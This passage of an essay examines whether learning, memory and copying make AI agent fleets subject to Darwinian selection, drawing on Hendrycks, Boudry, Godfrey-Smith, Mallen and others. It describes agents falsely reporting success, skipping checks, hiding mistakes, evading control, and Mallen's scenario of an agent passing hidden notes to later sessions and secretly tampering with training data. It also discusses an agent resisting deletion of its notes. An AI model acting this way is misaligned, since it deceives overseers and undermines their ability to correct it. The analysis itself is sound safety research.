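| Self-modifying agents | The scaffold's code, tools and instructions, usually in a new copy of the agent | Until someone replaces the code; archived versions remain | Yes, but with more effort as edits accumulate |

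## The view that change inside systems weakens the Darwinian argument

Hendrycks's argument depends on people or markets sorting AI systems, keeping some and dropping others. If agents can learn from their mistakes, there may be much less for sorting to do. The strongest case for this view has four steps:

1. (Learning) When each agent changes by learning, its learning rule and its experience explain the change. The explanation needs no sorting of variants.
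2. (Fewer replacements) An operator who can correct an agent doesn't have to replace it, so there are fewer rounds of selection.
3. (Direction) Learned changes respond to a problem, whereas genetic mutations are random.
4. (Sharing) When agents share what they learn, their lines of descent blur, and selection works on lines of descent.

The first two steps follow from general ideas about selection. The other two come from Boudry and Friederich, who argue in *The Selfish Machine* that AI development resembles biological evolution less than Hendrycks assumes.

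### Change without sorting

As the example of the ten agents showed, averages alone aren't enough to tell whether selection or learning produced a change, even when a trend lasts for many generations. In *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture*, Nettle (2020) simulated three populations of 1,000 singers over 20 generations. Each new singer learned from five members of the previous generation, and Nettle tracked how unpredictable the songs were.

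In the first population, singers with simpler songs attracted more pupils, whose songs on average matched their teachers'. In the second, pupils chose teachers at random but forgot details and filled the gaps with something more predictable. In the third, pupils preferred teachers with complicated songs but forgot so much that their own songs came out simpler than average. Songs became simpler in all three populations, and the graphs look almost identical. Selection explains the trend only in the first population, and in the third it favored more complicated songs.

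Biologists can often infer selection from a steady trend, because cells copy DNA in the same way whatever it codes for, which keeps the second term of the Price equation close to zero. Nettle argues that we cannot assume the term is this small for people, who forget, simplify and have purposes of their own. We cannot assume it for AI agents either, because a model that condenses ten notes into one alters their content, and may well alter it in the same direction every time.

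But selection can still operate alongside learning, as it did among the virtuosos' pupils. An operator who copies some agents more than others adds selection to whatever the agents learn. Selection can also shape the learning rules. In the 2026 paper *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (two biologists and an AI researcher) include these rules among the parts of an AI system that could evolve. If companies keep the rules that produce popular agents, selection shapes how agents learn even if it never acts on the agents themselves.

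Learning is also not necessarily safer than selection. A rule that rewards finishing quickly could teach all ten agents in the earlier example to skip their checks, without the delay of replacing the careful ones through selection.

### Fewer replacements

In 1906 the biologist Hugo de Vries called natural selection "only a sieve", because it can keep or discard only what already exists. Godfrey-Smith replies in a textbook chapter, *Evolution and Natural Selection*, that selection helps create new things if it happens repeatedly.

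Suppose a complex trait Y can arise only in individuals that already have a simpler trait X, and each individual with X has a 1 in 1,000 chance per generation of producing Y. If only one individual per generation has X, Y will take about 1,000 generations on average to appear. If X is useful and selection has spread it to 500 individuals, the chance that Y appears in the next generation is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 39%. Godfrey-Smith contrasts this process with the ancient cosmology of Empedocles, in which a single culling of monsters followed the beginning of the world. That culling could never have led to an eye, because its results did not feed into another round of variation.

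Correcting agents in place interrupts this process. When an agent skips its checks and the operator fixes its instructions, the agent stays in service and isn't replaced by a copy of another agent. Companies already do something similar with chatbots. In the blog version of *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry mentions that they rush to update the models when chatbots encourage suicide or urge journalists to leave their spouses.

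How much protection this gives depends on how many rounds of selection it would take to produce something dangerous. Boudry writes in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that a desire for self-preservation or dominance must either be programmed or "arise from thousands of generations of blind selection". His later essay *What Does AI Want?* puts the number in the millions. He doesn't derive either figure, but if either is roughly right, a fleet whose operator replaces agents twice a year is in no danger of evolving such a desire.

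These figures are about the origin of a new drive. Godfrey-Smith distinguishes explaining how a trait first arose from explaining how it became common, and a trait can become common quickly. In the simplest mathematical model of selection, if a type makes up a share p of the population, its share one generation later is

$$p' = \frac{p W_A}{p W_A + (1-p) W_B}$$

where W_A is the average number of offspring for that type and W_B is the average for everyone else. If one agent in 1,000 has a harmful habit, and agents with the habit leave twice as many copies as the others, half the fleet will have it after ten generations. Evolution doesn't have to invent the habit if agents can pick it up by learning. Fewer replacements therefore give good protection against the slow evolution of new drives, but much less against the spread of habits that some agents already have.

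Boudry argues that present models have no self-serving deception to spread. When a language model deceives someone, he argues, it is reproducing a pattern from human writing and has nothing to gain. A moth with deceptive wing markings doesn't understand what it is doing either, but its genes leave more copies when the deception works. Boudry sees no such feedback for a deployed model, since its future copies don't depend on whether anyone believes it. That may not remain true of agents. If an operator copies the agents that report the most completed tasks, an agent that falsely reports success will leave more copies, whatever its motives.

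Boudry also quotes the technologist Eric Drexler, who describes AI systems as loose collections of models that start up for brief tasks, with no persistent entity behind them. This description fits agents that start each session with no memory of earlier ones. An agent with months of notes about one customer is much more persistent, and the customer can keep or drop it as a whole. In this respect, continual learning makes agents more like the individuals in Darwin's theory, which counts against the view that it makes them less like those individuals.

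Selection can also happen without replacement, as it does among Lewontin's well-fed bacteria. Suppose an operator keeps all ten agents from the earlier example and adds ten more, all copies of the careless ones. The average rate of skipped checks rises from 20% to 25%, even though the operator has retired none of the original agents and none has changed. While companies are still adding agents, it matters which ones they copy, even if they diligently correct the ones they have.

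People can correct only the faults they notice. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, point out that people will have to judge complex AI systems by their outward behaviour, which limits how well they can test for rare catastrophic failures. Boudry accepts this but replies that dog breeders managed for millennia without knowing any genetics. But a rare fault in a dog doesn't do catastrophic damage, and breeders had many generations to notice it.

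### From paradigmatic to marginal cases

Lewontin's three conditions set a low bar. In 2009 Godfrey-Smith proposed a way to describe how far above it a population is. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, a review of the book of that name, explains three of the dimensions he used:

- H is the fidelity of inheritance. If it is too low, offspring don't resemble their parents closely enough for improvements to accumulate.
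- S is the extent to which differences in reproductive success depend on individuals' own features. When success is mostly luck or circumstance, the population drifts.
- C is the smoothness of the fitness landscape, meaning that small changes in an individual make small differences to its fitness. When C is low, a small change can be disastrous, and gradual improvement becomes difficult.

Each dimension is an axis in what Godfrey-Smith calls a Darwinian space. In paradigmatic populations, which score high on all three, selection can build complex adaptations such as eyes. Marginal populations meet the conditions only weakly or in an unusual way. *The Selfish Machine* gives the examples of computer viruses that spread without mutating and empires that grow without anything like offspring.

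Boudry and Friederich object that Hendrycks shows only that AI systems meet the minimal conditions. He leaves open, for instance, whether their "mutations" will be copying errors or deliberate changes by designers. In cells with a nucleus, copying DNA introduces at most about one mutation per ten billion base pairs per generation, while a computer normally copies a file of weights perfectly. Almost all the differences between agents must therefore come from designers or from what the agents learn, so these sources matter much more to Hendrycks's analogy than copying errors do.

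Boudry and Friederich add three more dimensions: whether traits pass only from parent to offspring, whether variation is directed, and whether selection is blind. They think AI is far from the paradigm on all three. The table applies all six dimensions to agents that learn.

| Dimension | Paradigmatic case | Agents that learn |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity (H) | High, with occasional mutations | Perfect for copied files; lower if the operator wipes or rewrites memories |
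| Success due to own features (S) | High | Mixed; a company's marketing and reach also matter |
| Smoothness (C) | High | Doubtful for code; about half the self-edits in the Darwin Gödel Machine left no working agent |
| Transmission | From parents only | From predecessors, other agents and rival companies |
| Source of variation | Undirected | Partly directed, by engineers and by learning |
| Selection | Blind | Mostly by people |

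On this scale, learning agents are some way from paradigm Darwinian populations, and Boudry and Friederich are right that Hendrycks can't assume everything biologists know about lions applies to them. But a marginally Darwinian process can still be harmful. The harmful habit that spread through half a fleet in ten generations needed only faithful copying and a difference in the number of copies.

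### Direction and foresight

Biologists call mutations random because, as Lewontin explains in *The Organism as the Subject and Object of Evolution*, the causes of new variations operate without regard to what the organism needs. By contrast, an AI agent that adds "start the database first" to its notes does so because its tests failed, so the variation already fits the problem before any selection takes place.

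Boudry and Friederich consider this the most important difference between AI and paradigmatic evolution. Biological evolution mostly proceeds by small modifications, but technology can change a lot at once because designers can predict some results. Aircraft designers, for example, know some aerodynamics, so they can predict what a new wing will do. Directed change can also reduce the variation that selection needs. If ten agents meet the same problem and all learn the same solution, they no longer differ in how they handle it.

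Yet Boudry and Friederich concede that Lewontin's conditions do not specify where variation comes from. Natural selection still occurs if a guided search supplies the variants, and Godfrey-Smith notes that new variations may even tend towards useful traits. An agent's note about the database was a directed change, but if the operator then copies that agent more than the others, the note spreads by selection. Boudry and Friederich put more weight on who selects than on where the variation comes from.

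Müller and colleagues draw nearly the opposite conclusion from the same premise. According to The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*, they expect directed changes to make AI evolve faster than life did, because AI does not have to wait for useful changes to arise by chance. Selection may then explain a smaller share of how AI changes, but it can still have useful variants to act on sooner.

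"Directed" also has two meanings. In the reassuring one, somebody foresees what a change will do, as an aircraft designer does. Learning from reward can be directed in a much weaker sense. In Edward Thorndike and B. F. Skinner's theory of animal learning, an animal tries out behaviours more or less haphazardly and repeats those that had good consequences. Godfrey-Smith notes that this theory exaggerates the role of trial and error in humans and animals, who can also reason and plan. But it fairly describes some ways of training AI. Suppose a program marks an agent's answers as right or wrong, and training makes the successful responses more likely. If the agent sometimes skips a safety check and still gets the answer right, training will reinforce the skipping too. The change is directed towards higher marks, but neither the developer nor the agent planned it.

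Self-modification doesn't guarantee foresight either. The analysis of the Darwin Gödel Machine's logs found no sign that its edits targeted the failures that prompted them. Newer systems compare several attempts before they edit, which may improve their foresight. Researchers still need to measure how well each system understands its own changes.

Boudry and Friederich partly anticipate this problem. They admit that engineers understand deep learning systems poorly, and that AI development may be returning to the kind of trial and error farmers used before modern genetics, which sometimes went wrong, as when new potato varieties turned out to be poisonous. They reply that such selection still isn't blind in the way that favours selfishness, because people choose what to keep. Their argument then depends on what people choose to copy rather than on the direction of change. If people choose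 badly or stop choosing, directed variation gives no protection by itself.

### Shared lessons and tangled descent

Most animals inherit their genes only from their parents, so their lines of descent branch like a tree. AI companies, however, borrow from one another, and agents can read the same shared notes. *The Selfish Machine* argues that the more freely innovations pass between lineages, the more tangled the tree becomes and the less natural selection can achieve. Godfrey-Smith holds a similar view of human culture. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he thinks Darwinian patterns vanish once people combine too many sources of information and handle them too intelligently.

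The example of the ten agents shows how this works. When the operator replaced four careful agents with copies of careless ones, the average rate of skipped checks rose from 20% to 28%. Suppose instead that each agent in the new fleet takes only a share h of its rate from its own predecessor, and the rest from the old fleet's average. The new average is then

$$\bar{Z}_{\text{new}} = 20 + 8h$$

With no sharing (h = 1), the figure is 28%, as before. With h = ½ it is 24%, and with h = 0 it stays at 20%, because the agents inherit nothing distinctive from their predecessors. The gap between careful and careless agents also shrinks from 20 points to 20h points, which leaves less variation for the next round of selection.

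But the dilution depends on everyone learning from the whole fleet equally. Nettle's singers each had five teachers, so their lines of descent were mixed, yet selection still simplified their songs when singers with simpler songs attracted more pupils. Nettle counts a singer's fitness as the number of learners it influences, and nothing in the Price equation limits a learner to one or two parents. If all ten agents replace their notes with those of whichever agent finishes soonest, that agent has ten successors and the other nine have none, which is about as strong as selection can be. Bacteria also pass genes between lineages, as Boudry and Friederich mention, and they still evolve resistance to antibiotics.

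Sharing can even remove a safeguard. When traits pass only from parent to offspring, a habit that makes customers drop an agent tends to disappear with the agent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cultural Evolution* notes that once individuals learn from others besides their parents, a trait may spread even if it reduces the fitness of those who have it. So whether sharing weakens selection depends on what agents share and whom they learn from. Averaging over a large fleet weakens selection considerably, while copying from the most successful agent strengthens it.

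### Agents that plan their own changes

Boudry and Friederich take the argument furthest when they discuss self-improving AI. They argue that advanced AI systems that escaped human control would not necessarily undergo blind evolution. Systems that understood their own situation could decide which features to develop, keep or remove. They ask why a superintelligent AI would submit to "a bumbling process of blind and unguided evolution" when it could design its own successors.

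Human history gives this idea some support. Natural selection produced human brains, and people then used them to breed crops, edit genes and write down laws that had once developed by custom. Godfrey-Smith argues more generally that variation and selection can produce something that makes further improvements in a different way, such as by reasoning. An AI system that could reliably predict the effects of its own edits would be another example.

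The argument works best for a single system without rivals. Suppose a hundred agents each carefully plan their own changes, and customers then keep the twenty they like best and order copies of them. Each agent used foresight in changing itself, but the plans still supply variation, and the customers select among the agents. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge the same pattern among companies, where each company plans but market competition can still produce results that none of them intended. They give no reason why self-improving AI systems would escape this pattern, unless the systems coordinated with one another or one of them eliminated the competition.

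A system can also use foresight to pursue whatever aims it already has. An agent that had learned to avoid being switched off could plan its edits to itself around that aim, and would probably advance it more effectively than blind selection would. Boudry and Friederich call recursive self-modification speculative and poorly understood. They agree that people should take seriously scenarios in which AI outcompetes humans, but argue that blind selection for selfishness would not be the main worry in them.

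That claim is plausible, and the view as a whole counts against one route to selfish AI, in which a drive to survive or dominate builds up over many generations of unguided selection. But it does not show that changing agents are safe in general. Boudry and Friederich set aside deception that appears without such a gradual build-up, because it would not be Darwinian, and they remark that in a catastrophe this would be "a small consolation to humans". For example, an agent could learn from its own rewards to hide its mistakes without any earlier generations, and it would be hard to correct for as long as it hid them well.

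## The view that change inside systems strengthens the Darwinian argument

Computers copy files almost perfectly, which poses a difficulty for the Darwinian argument because selection needs inherited differences. A company that runs ten thousand agents on one model, with the same instructions and empty memories, gains nothing by keeping some and dropping others, because they are all the same. Their answers may differ, since language models choose words partly at random, but a copy of an agent that happened to answer well is no more likely to answer well than a copy of any other.

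Agents that learn will differ in lasting ways after a month with different customers. If the operator then copies an agent together with its memory or adapter, the copy starts with whatever the original had learned. The agents therefore vary because of their experience, and their copies inherit that variation. The only other condition for natural selection is that some agents are copied more than others.

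### Ten identical agents

In the earlier example, five of the ten agents were careful from the start and five were careless. Suppose instead that all ten start out skipping the check on 20% of tasks. Five then work for customers who complain about errors, and these agents' skip rate falls to 10%. The other five work to tight deadlines, and their skip rate rises to 30%. The average across all ten is still 20%, and what happens next depends on the operator.

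- The operator replaces the careful five with copies of the careless five, memories included, because the careless ones finish sooner. All ten now skip 30% of checks. Use splits them again, into five at 20% and five at 40%, and the operator again copies the careless half. In three rounds the average goes from 20% to 30%, 40% and 50%.
- The operator makes the same choices but resets every agent afterwards, wiping what it has learned. The average returns to 20% each time.
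- The operator copies none of them. If the same customers keep pushing the same way, a second round leaves five agents at 0% and five at 40%. The spread has doubled and the average is still 20%.
- The operator copies the careful half. The average falls to 10% after one round and to zero after two.

The average moves here only when learning and copying occur together. Learning alone pushes as many agents down as up, and because the agents start out identical, copying alone leaves the average unchanged.

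The Price equation gives a strange result for the first case. If we measure the agents after use and just before copying, this is ordinary selection: the careless five leave two successors each, the careful five leave none, and the covariance is 10 points. But at the start of the round all ten agents are at 20%, and a trait that doesn't vary can't covary with anything. Measured from there, the covariance is zero and the whole rise falls into the second term, which we can split further:

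$$\mathrm{E}_w(\Delta Z) = \mathrm{E}(\Delta Z) + \mathrm{Cov}(w, \Delta Z) = 0 + 10$$

The agents' changes averaged zero, but average sloppiness rose because the agents that got sloppier were the ones that left successors. Godfrey-Smith declines to assign the term for this effect to either selection or inheritance, and in this example it accounts for the entire rise. An auditor who inspected the fleet only at the start of each month would see ten identical agents getting worse together, and would probably blame the learning. To see the selection, the auditor would need to know what each agent was like just before the operator copied or discarded it.

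Real copying probably falls between the first two cases, since some of what an agent has learned will be lost. Suppose each copy keeps only half of the difference between its original and the released state. The average then rises to 25%, 27.5% and 28.75%, and never passes 30%. In general, if copies keep a share k of the difference, the average settles 10k/(1 − k) points above where it started. With k = 0.8, it would settle at 60%. Even a partial reset therefore limits how far selection can strengthen a habit, though the limit may be too high to be very reassuring.

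The example assumes that experience keeps making the agents more different from one another. The argument is therefore stronger for habits that depend on whom an agent works for than for facts that every agent would discover anyway.

The fourth case is a more serious problem for the argument that such learning leads to dangerous AI. Learned differences help an operator who copies careful agents as much as one who copies careless ones. Learning makes selection more powerful but doesn't determine which traits it favors, so Hendrycks still needs the claim that competition will make people copy the wrong agents.

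### Simulations of learning and evolution

Learning can speed up evolution even if nobody inherits what was learned. Biologists call this the Baldwin effect, after the psychologist James Mark Baldwin, who proposed it in 1896. Hinton and Nowlan (1987), in *How Learning Can Guide Evolution*, were the first to show in a simulation how large the effect could be.

Their organisms have a brain with 20 possible connections and one gene for each. Only one complete wiring is useful. A gene can fix its connection correctly, fix it incorrectly, or leave it as a switch for the organism to set by learning. Each organism tries random settings of its switches, up to 1,000 times, and the sooner it finds the right wiring, the more offspring it tends to have. The offspring inherit the genes, including the switches, but not the settings their parents found.

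Without learning, an organism with 19 correct genes does no better than one with none, so selection can't favor partial solutions. All 20 genes have to be right by chance, and the odds of that are about one in a million. Even then, mating with an ordinary partner would probably break up the correct set. With learning, an organism that has 15 correct genes and five switches finds the right wiring after about 32 guesses on average. It does almost as well as an organism born with that wiring, so selection can favor organisms that are close. In Hinton and Nowlan's runs, only the learners solved the problem.

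But Fontanari and Santos (2017) point out in *The revival of the Baldwin Effect* that the original runs were too short to show learned behaviour becoming innate. The incorrect genes died out, but many switches remained, which shows only that selection favours the ability to learn. They let the simulation run until every organism was genetically identical, and repeated it up to 100 million times. The fully innate wiring took over in 16.7% of runs with learning, and they estimate that it would do so in about one run in ten million without it.

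They also found that learning can be too easy. If organisms get many guesses, being born with the last few connections in place gives hardly any advantage, so the switches tend to stay. For 20 connections, the innate wiring would have been more likely to take over with a limit of roughly 250 guesses than it was with the limit of 1,000.

Nothing learned passes to the next generation in this simulation, as if every organism were reset at birth. This shows that resets do not fully protect against selection. The reset in the ten-agent example worked completely only because all ten agents returned to the same state. Suppose an operator runs two versions of an agent, wipes both every month, and keeps the version whose agents were finishing tasks soonest by the end of the month. If one version learns more readily to skip checks, the operator will select for that readiness, even though nothing the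 agents learn survives a wipe.

It is hard to say how much this matters for AI. Hinton and Nowlan called their example extreme and stressed that the Baldwin effect helps only where evolution would otherwise have trouble finding a solution. If each small improvement brings some benefit, selection can accumulate them without help from learning. Their organisms also have to recognise the right wiring when they find it. A coding agent with reliable tests can recognise a correct solution, but many other agents have no comparable check.

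Hinton and Nowlan also explained why it would be difficult for an organism to inherit the lessons directly. Something would have to work backwards from the learned behaviour to the genes that produce it, and the path from genes to behaviour is far too complicated to reverse. AI agents mostly don't have this problem. If an agent saves a note about starting the database, an operator can pass on the lesson by copying the file.

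In *Lamarck's Revenge*, Luo, Miras and colleagues (2023) used simulated robots to test what direct inheritance adds. Evolution shaped the robots' bodies, which had up to ten modules, and the controllers that drove their joints. Each newborn robot practised steering itself through a series of target points 280 times. The experiment had two versions, which differed only in what offspring inherited. In one, the program wrote the practised controller back into the parent's genes, so its offspring started from there. In the other, offspring inherited the controller the parent had been born with, apart from mutations.

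After 30 generations, the robots that inherited what their parents had learned scored about 25% higher than the other group, averaged over 20 repetitions. They reached the other group's final level after about 14 generations. Their newborns performed better before any practice, partly because offspring in this group had bodies more like their parents', so the inherited controller fitted.

The environment never changed in this experiment, which favors inheritance. Luo and colleagues warned that what parents had learned might mislead their offspring if the environment changed, and earlier simulations outside robotics had found this effect. But the same group's follow-up, *Lamarckian Inheritance Improves Robot Evolution in Dynamic Environments* (2024), found that inheritance still helped when the ground changed between flat and rugged.

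De Bruin, Glette and Ellefsen (2026), in *Lamarckian Inheritance in Dynamic Environments*, explain the conflict. They evolved soft simulated robots for 100 generations under three conditions:

- The robots crossed rugged ground that changed at random between generations. Inheriting learned controllers helped, however large the changes were, because a way of walking that works on one rough surface mostly works on another.
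- The robots had to move right in one generation and left in the next, and could not tell which. Inheritance hurt, since each generation started out well trained to go the wrong way.
- The directions alternated as before, but the robots had a sensor for the right direction. Inheritance helped again. After a few generations the robots inherited controllers that worked both ways.

Inherited lessons did worse only when the new conditions required the opposite behaviour and the robot could not detect this. AI agents can also face this problem, for example when an agent copies a habit of writing short, blunt answers and loses the next customer. But most agents are more like the robots with the sensor, because a language model can usually tell from its instructions whom it is working for, and a note can include when it applies ("for this client, keep it short").

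These experiments are good evidence that selection works faster on agents that inherit what they learn. They provide little evidence about whether the resulting agents would be selfish, because the researchers chose the measure of success and the robots improved on it. Luo and colleagues also found that the robots' bodies became alike sooner when learning was inherited, which they take as a sign that the robots that inherited learning converged on good bodies faster.

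### Evolvable AI

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argue that "evolvable AI" may soon emerge, meaning systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of deployment can all undergo Darwinian evolution. The definition doesn't mention intelligence. HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* (2026), a press release from the institute where Szathmáry works, gives the example of the rabies virus, which has no brain but manipulates the behaviour of mammals that have one. Müller and colleagues therefore expect evolvable AI to become risky well before AI matches human intelligence in all areas.

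Acquired traits are central to the case for urgency. The Brighter Side of News lists several ways a learned improvement can become heritable. An operator can write it back into the weights that later versions start from, or keep it as an adapter, a small removable file of weight corrections. Developers can also merge models, combining the weights of two or more into one. Suppose one company's agent learns to negotiate with suppliers and another's learns to draft contracts. A merge could give a third agent much of both skills, along with any bad habits the two had picked up.

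*Instrumental succession*, a 2026 article, stretches the idea further by comparing the initial training of language models to the inheritance of acquired traits, because habits of speech that people picked up during their lives end up built into the model. The comparison is loose because the model takes in mostly what humans have learned, and because the same text goes into every copy, which creates no differences between copies for selection to act on.

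According to Open Forum's *The evolution of AI*, Müller and colleagues argue that a language model would not be limited to traits it happens to learn. It could predict what it would need to survive and replicate, look for code that meets that need, and add the code to itself. They compare this to bacteria that take up resistance genes from unrelated bacteria, and to cancers, which reuse the body's existing growth programs. An agent with access to public code would have a very large amount to draw on.

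This would make imperfect control riskier. According to the press release, any imperfect attempt to control how AI systems reproduce will select most strongly for traits that help them escape that control, much as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Bacteria have to acquire resistance by mutation or by picking up the right gene, whereas an agent could find a way around a restriction by trial and error, store the method, and pass it on the same day.

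Müller and colleagues cite Tierra, a digital world that the ecologist Tom Ray built more than 30 years ago, as evidence that selfish behaviour can evolve in software. In Tierra, short programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processor time, and Ray gave them no other goal. Parasites soon evolved that saved resources by leaving out the copying instructions and using their neighbours' instead. Hosts that resisted the parasites appeared next, followed by parasites of the parasites and cooperative programs that cheats later exploited.

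Tierra is good evidence that selfishness needs neither intelligence nor malice, which supports Hendrycks's selfishness step. But it is not evidence about acquired traits, because its programs varied through random changes and learned nothing during their lives. Nobody chose which programs to copy, either, and Müller and colleagues themselves expect selfishness mainly in such "ecosystem" scenarios, and less in "breeder" scenarios, where people control reproduction. Boudry, replying in Quillette, also argues that the outcome depends on the selection pressures and on who controls reproduction.

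Deliberately acquired traits raise another problem. An agent that looks for code to help it replicate must already be trying to replicate, or somebody must have told it to. Planning could then make the agent good at replicating within days, which is alarming, but planning can't explain where the aim came from. Selection plays a role only if some of these agents then leave more copies than others.

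People can check whether they do. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, a letter about the paper, Rana and Singh (2026) propose that risk assessments cover the whole system around a model, including whether it contains an evolutionary loop.

### Selection among memories

An agent that nobody ever copies can still contain a population. In the theory of immunity that Lewontin described, an animal changes during its life because some of its cells multiply faster than others. An agent could change in the same way if some of the notes in its memory multiplied faster than others.

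*From Reflection to Co-Evolution* (2026) describes a system of this kind. After finishing a task, the agent picks out the decisions that mattered most and extracts a memory from each. The system keeps some of these memories and drops the rest. The ones it keeps guide later tasks, which produce new candidate memories. The model's weights do not change during this process.

All three of Lewontin's conditions can hold for such notes. The notes differ in content, and some last longer or give rise to more new notes than others. A note also resembles its successors, if we define those as the note itself when it stays in the store, any reworded version of it, and any new note the agent writes after acting on it.

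Suppose 10% of an agent's notes recommend some shortcut, and that each time the agent tidies its notes, each of these leaves, on average, 1.5 times as many successors as each of the others. After six rounds, they make up 56% of the store. The agent has no rivals, its operator has never replaced or copied it, and its weights have not changed since release. Seen from outside, the agent has changed its behaviour, which is transformational change, but this happened because one kind of note displaced another inside it.

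An operator who corrects agents in place avoids selection among agents, but the memory system may still run a round of selection among notes every night. That possibility matters for the opposing view, which holds that such an operator avoids rounds of selection.

A note can also survive without being useful. *From Reflection to Co-Evolution* points out that a plausible lesson may only repeat what the model would have done anyway, or may encourage the wrong action, and that success on a whole task doesn't show which memory helped. If a system keeps whatever was in the context window when a task succeeded, a bad note can last for months because it often appears alongside good ones. Biologists call the same effect in genes hitchhiking, in which a harmful gene spreads because it sits close to a helpful one on the chromosome. *From Reflection to Co-Evolution* proposes replaying the decision that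 a memory came from to check how much the memory changes the agent's choice and whether it changes it in the right direction.

Designers increasingly apply evolutionary methods to memory. *EvoDisco* (2026) observes that these methods typically decide which experiences to keep, and proposes that agents also choose how to reorganise them. In *Organon* (2026), a system that searches for solutions to scientific and programming problems, records of past attempts came to steer which attempts the agent built on next. This selection could fail silently, as it did on one task where the agent was supposed to favour attempts on new topics. The topic labels were in a format its software couldn't read, so the agent selected on empty data until it noticed that the topics were missing from its log.

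The main objection is that memory systems rewrite notes instead of copying them. Mem0, an example in *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (2025), merges new facts with old entries and deletes contradictions. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) describes agents that continually modify their stored memories. A note that replaces ten others has ten parents and may not look much like any of them. This is poor inheritance by Godfrey-Smith's measure of fidelity, and small advantages could easily be lost in rewriting before they accumulate.

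The objection is right about a lot of ordinary memory, such as facts about a customer, but it is weaker for skill files, which systems often store and reuse word for word. A paraphrase can also change every word of a note but keep its advice. "Skip slow tests before a deadline" and "prioritise speed when time is short" share little wording, but an agent that reads either may skip the same test. Deleting contradictions could also make selection harsher. If there is one note in favour of the check and another in favour of skipping it, a system that deletes all contradictions will remove one of them entirely.

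### Values that motivate their own spread

So far, notes and habits have spread because an operator or a memory system happened to keep them. In *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* (2025), Alex Mallen, a researcher at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, argues that some values would spread because the agents that hold them want them to. He considers an agent that usually behaves well but occasionally adopts a long-term aim that requires influence. Such an aim gives the agent a reason to care what later sessions value, because they could help achieve it, whereas an agent that only wants to finish today's task has no such reason. So of all the values an agent might briefly hold, it is most likely to pass on these long-term aims.

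Mallen's example is an agent that dislikes some aspect of how its developer treats AI systems. It usually does little about this, but occasionally it leaves a prominent note in a memory store that people can't read, urging later sessions to take the matter up. Those sessions read the note, and some add to it. Eventually the concern could become strong enough for the agent to act against the developer, for instance by secretly tampering with the data for the next model. Mallen says the agent's motives in this story might even be justifiable.

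The argument depends on how readily such an aim spreads through an agent's memory. Suppose a fresh agent adopts the aim in one session out of 1,000, and each session with the aim leaves notes that lead, on average, R later sessions to adopt it too. If R is below 1, the share of sessions with the aim settles at about 0.001/(1 − R), which is 0.2% when R is 0.5 and 1% when R is 0.9. If R is above 1, the share keeps growing until the aim is common or somebody steps in. Testing before release can estimate the initial rate of one in 1,000, but it can't easily estimate R, which depends on everything that later builds up in memory. Mallen similarly argues that developers may be unable to simulate in advance the accumulated selection pressure on an agent's memories.

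Mallen called the risk speculative in 2025 but was more worried in Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* (2026). Mallen described ambitious long-term goals as "sticky" and considered their spread during use the most plausible way for AI systems to become consistently hostile in the near future. A model that was hostile from the start would have to deceive its developer through most of its training and testing, whereas one that turns hostile during use would have nothing to hide at that stage. Mallen still thought such spread quite unlikely with the models of the time, which were too unreliable and too poor at stealth and long-term planning, but expected these limitations to disappear soon.

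A commenter on the Alignment Forum, where researchers discuss AI safety, raised the main objection in the discussion of *The case for countermeasures*. The commenter argued that training also selects among behaviours, and much more intensely than a memory system does. If training did not produce an agent that seeks power, the milder selection among its text memories is very unlikely to. The commenter added that long-term values would lose to short-term ones. A memory whose benefit shows only after a six-month project goes through two rounds of selection in a year, while one that helps within a day goes through hundreds. A habit that becomes 1% more common every day grows 38-fold in a year, while a value that doubles every six months grows only fourfold. The commenter therefore expected sloppy work and tricks for scoring well to spread through memory, rather than plans to take over.

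Mallen replied that an agent has little occasion to think about the long term during training, because almost nothing it does there has any effect after the exercise ends. During use, its work persists and later sessions continue it, so an agent that cares about a project has an obvious reason to make sure that its successors care too. Mallen also doubted that the impatient habits would compete. An agent that cares only about its score on the current task doesn't care about spreading either, so the first agent to exploit the memory system might well be one with long-term aims.

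The commenter accepted that long-term thinking comes more naturally during use, but doubted that any short text could turn a well-behaved model into a schemer while its weights stay fixed. Mallen agreed that good behaviour in training lowers the risk. Their remaining differences are largely about R and the medium in which memories are stored. Both expected plain text to have less effect than memories in forms that people can't read, and the commenter thought predictions about the latter were hardly possible.

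Selection could also work without scheming. Raymond D, in another online discussion, points out that if developers become good at screening out malicious intentions, selection will still favour sincere beliefs and harmless intentions that happen to replicate well. For example, an agent might sincerely believe that its notes are too valuable to delete and write that down for its successors, and a screen for malicious intentions would not catch this.

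## The view that drift is the danger, with or without selection

In the first example, all ten agents got sloppier and their customers were worse off, even though nobody had copied or replaced any of the agents. Some researchers think this is the kind of change to worry about. If an agent can become dangerous just by learning, the dispute over Darwinism misses the main risk.

A 2026 sequence of posts on LessWrong, a discussion site that many AI safety researchers use, sets out this view in detail. Its third post, *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, describes two problems. Continual learning could change an agent's goals and values after release. Developers would also lose what the post calls the last-mover advantage. At present, safety training and testing come after almost everything else a model learns, so little can undo them later. If an agent keeps learning while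 it works, that learning comes after the safety training and could undo it.

The post also covers Mallen's argument that some values spread between agents through shared memory. The other mechanisms need only one agent.

### Learning whatever the job rewards

Before release, a developer can choose the tasks a model trains on, remove the ones that reward cheating and add examples of good conduct. After release, the model trains on whatever data its job supplies. The LessWrong post treats this as an extra phase of training whose objective is success at the job, and compares it to how jobs change people. People who bill by the hour can become less honest about their time, and salespeople often get better at manipulation.

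The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) imagines a coding assistant, CodeBot, whose weights update whenever users accept or reject its suggestions. CodeBot refuses a request about breaking into a system, and the user objects that they are a security professional testing it. Most users who object like this are telling the truth. Over thousands of conversations CodeBot learns to give in sooner, although nobody has attacked it. User satisfaction won't correct the mistake, because if 95 of every 100 such users are honest and five are criminals, all 100 are pleased when CodeBot gives in.

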